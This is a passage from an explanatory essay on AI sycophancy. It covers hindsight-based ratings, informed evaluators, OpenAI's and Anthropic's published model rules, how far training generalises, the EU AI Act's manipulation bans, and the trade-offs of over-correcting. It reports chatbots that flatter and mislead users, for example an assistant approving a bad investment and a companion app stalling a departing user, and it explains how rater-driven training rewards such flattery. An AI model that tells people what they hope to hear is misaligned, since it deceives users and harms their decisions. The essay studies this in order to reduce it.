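| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The true value is −1 for a product that lacks what the customer needs, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, so no one could tell from these first ratings which one had misled them.

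But hindsight is easy to apply in a shop, because a television either has 8K or it doesn't. To train Marta's assistant this way, a simulator would have to predict from the accounts what would happen to the fund months later. Hindsight helps even less with quarrels, because people may never find out who was at fault. Training with hindsight also had little effect on sycophancy in general. On a published test where lower scores are better, the untrained model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the model trained with hindsight 0.667.

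Hindsight can also fail to reveal the opposite mistake, in which a chatbot talks someone out of a good purchase. People who bought nothing didn't learn any more about the products, so they had no reason to rate such a chatbot lower.

### Better-informed evaluators and rewards for candour

A simpler remedy is to show evaluators what the model saw. An evaluator who has read the fund's accounts can tell that a cheerful yes is wrong. Informed evaluators cost more, but an invented example suggests that a fairly small number could be enough. Suppose evaluators who haven't read the accounts pick the flattering answer 55% of the time, while those who have read them pick the honest answer 90% of the time. If a share q of evaluators have read the accounts, the honest answer wins more than half of all comparisons when

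0.9q + 0.45(1 − q) > 0.5

This is true when q, the share of evaluators who are informed, is more than about 11%, or one in nine. If uninformed evaluators chose flattery 65% of the time, q would have to be about 27%. Once q is high enough, the same training that turns a slight preference for flattery into a habit would strengthen a slight preference for honesty instead. But the reward model needs the accounts as input too, or it can't learn which answers were wrong.

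Companies can also reward candour directly. The Anthropic reward model that favoured honesty as well as helpfulness didn't make risky answers more common, as following users' ratings might have, but it didn't make them much rarer either. Because safety examples and filters partly backfired in the experiments with gameable users, a company that trains a model not to flatter people has to check what the model does instead. A good reward for candour would apply the two tests of Marta's assistant during training, so that the assistant's verdict depends on the accounts and not on her hopes.

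### What do companies tell their models?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that forbid their models to flatter users. Under OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and the assistant should give constructive criticism instead of handing out praise. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section that discourages the assistant from fostering isolation or emotional reliance on itself.

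Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to be sycophantic or encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It allows reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for a piece of code without wanting to learn how to write it. When people come to Claude for emotional support, it should provide that support and help them find other sources. The constitution also treats influencing someone in a way they would be upset to learn about as a warning sign of manipulation. This is close to asking whether Marta would still approve once she knew what the assistant knew.

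Rules alone don't change how a model behaves. OpenAI's rules prohibited sycophancy in February 2025, two months before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. A rule only makes a difference if it affects training and the tests used to decide whether a model is ready for release.

### Does this training carry over to new situations?

Nobody can train a model on every question a hopeful person might ask, so it has to be candid in situations it wasn't trained on. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how well good behaviour carries over to new situations in older Claude models. After training to give people advice about ethical dilemmas, a model almost stopped misbehaving when it faced fictional dilemmas of its own. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test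 improved the model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits.

Training against flattery may work in a similar way. If a model has learned only to pass sycophancy tests, it may still tell Marta what she hopes to hear. It may be more honest with her if it has learned why false reassurance harms people. But the experiments measured misbehaviour in dilemmas, which may have little in common with agreeing too readily with a pleasant user.

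Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings could be right, because some kinds of training may carry over much better than others. A company that has trained its model to be candid about business plans should therefore check separately how it responds when users bring up quarrels, symptoms or grand theories.

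### What does the EU AI Act ban?

Two of the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act are relevant to the exploitation of wants. The bans have applied since February 2025, and companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that materially distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even without a manipulative technique. Both bans apply whether distorting behaviour is the aim or just the effect, but only if the result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

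If Marta lived in the EU, her £30,000 loss would probably count as significant. But the company could say that nobody designed the assistant to deceive her and that it said yes by mistake. A regulator could reply that the law doesn't require the company to intend harm. The word "purposefully" would still make the case uncertain, and the regulator would also have to show that she wouldn't have invested anyway. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would hardly help her, since wanting to retire early isn't the kind of vulnerability it lists.

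Several other cases probably fall outside both bans:

- A person who wrongly hears that they were right in a quarrel may lose a friend, but it would be hard to prove that this was significant harm or that the assistant caused it.
- A reader steered towards a sponsored novel loses a few dollars.
- A companion app that says it has "one more thing" to tell a departing user costs that person a minute or two.
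- Loneliness or grief can make someone easy to exploit, but the Act doesn't name either as a vulnerability.

According to the Act's introductory text, harm that builds up over time can count, so the Act might cover an assistant that has spent months reassuring someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The same text says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, aren't in themselves banned manipulation. Without a threshold for harm, the Act might forbid a lot of ordinary encouragement and salesmanship. Older EU consumer law bans misleading sales practices without requiring significant harm, so it may cover some commercial cases where the harm is smaller.

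### What if the model contradicts people who are right?

A model can become less sycophantic just by disagreeing more, but this can increase its total mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 users are right and 200 are wrong. A sycophantic model wrongly contradicts 16 of the users who are right and agrees with 100 of those who are wrong, making 116 mistakes. After crude training against sycophancy, it contradicts 120 who are right and agrees with only 40 who are wrong, making 160 mistakes.

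Fraud education and payment warnings also put some people off genuine offers. But wrongly doubting a sound plan may only take someone an afternoon of checking, while Marta lost her savings because a bad plan was wrongly approved. If wrongly approving a plan does three times as much harm as wrongly doubting one, the crude training is worthwhile, because it reduces the total harm from 316 units to 240. Developers can do better by training on cases where the user is right as well as cases where the user is wrong, just as a good sycophancy test includes both.

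### Who decides what people should want?

A more serious objection is that someone has to decide what is good for users, and a company or regulator may substitute its own tastes for theirs. Gârbacea defends people's right to set their own preferences but accepts that adapting to those preferences risks psychological manipulation. Gârbacea therefore proposes personalising within limits, with the same safety rules for everyone.

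Under this approach, Marta would decide the tone of the answer, the amount of detail and whether to gamble, but what the accounts show doesn't depend on her preferences. Telling her what they show is hardly paternalistic, because she can still invest. Refusing to discuss the fund or blocking the transfer would be much harder to justify.

Some people don't want the facts, such as a seriously ill person who asks not to hear the odds of recovery. An assistant can respect that without inventing better odds. Hindsight training raises a harder problem, because it replaces what a person says now with a model's guess at what they would say later. Developers can limit this by simulating only facts, such as whether a fund pays out, and by checking the simulated verdicts against those of real people. But someone still has to choose how much later to ask, and people may feel differently about a risky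 decision after one year than after ten.

### Will users leave for a more agreeable product?

A company that makes its model more candid may lose users to a competitor that doesn't. When people could choose among three chatbots, more than half chose the flattering one.

Honesty may hurt companies less than they fear, though. In the study by Liang and colleagues, people at first rated the honest chatbot only 0.05 points lower, and they rated it more than a point higher once they learned the outcome. A shop that wants customers to come back has good reason to care about that later rating. Customers may also accept an unwelcome answer more readily if the assistant suggests an alternative that meets their need, such as a safer way for Marta to save for an early retirement.

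Competition is least likely to reward candour with people about their quarrels and grand theories, because they may never discover that they were misled. Rules that apply to every company would remove the advantage of flattering people about these subjects, but Article 5 seldom covers such flattery.
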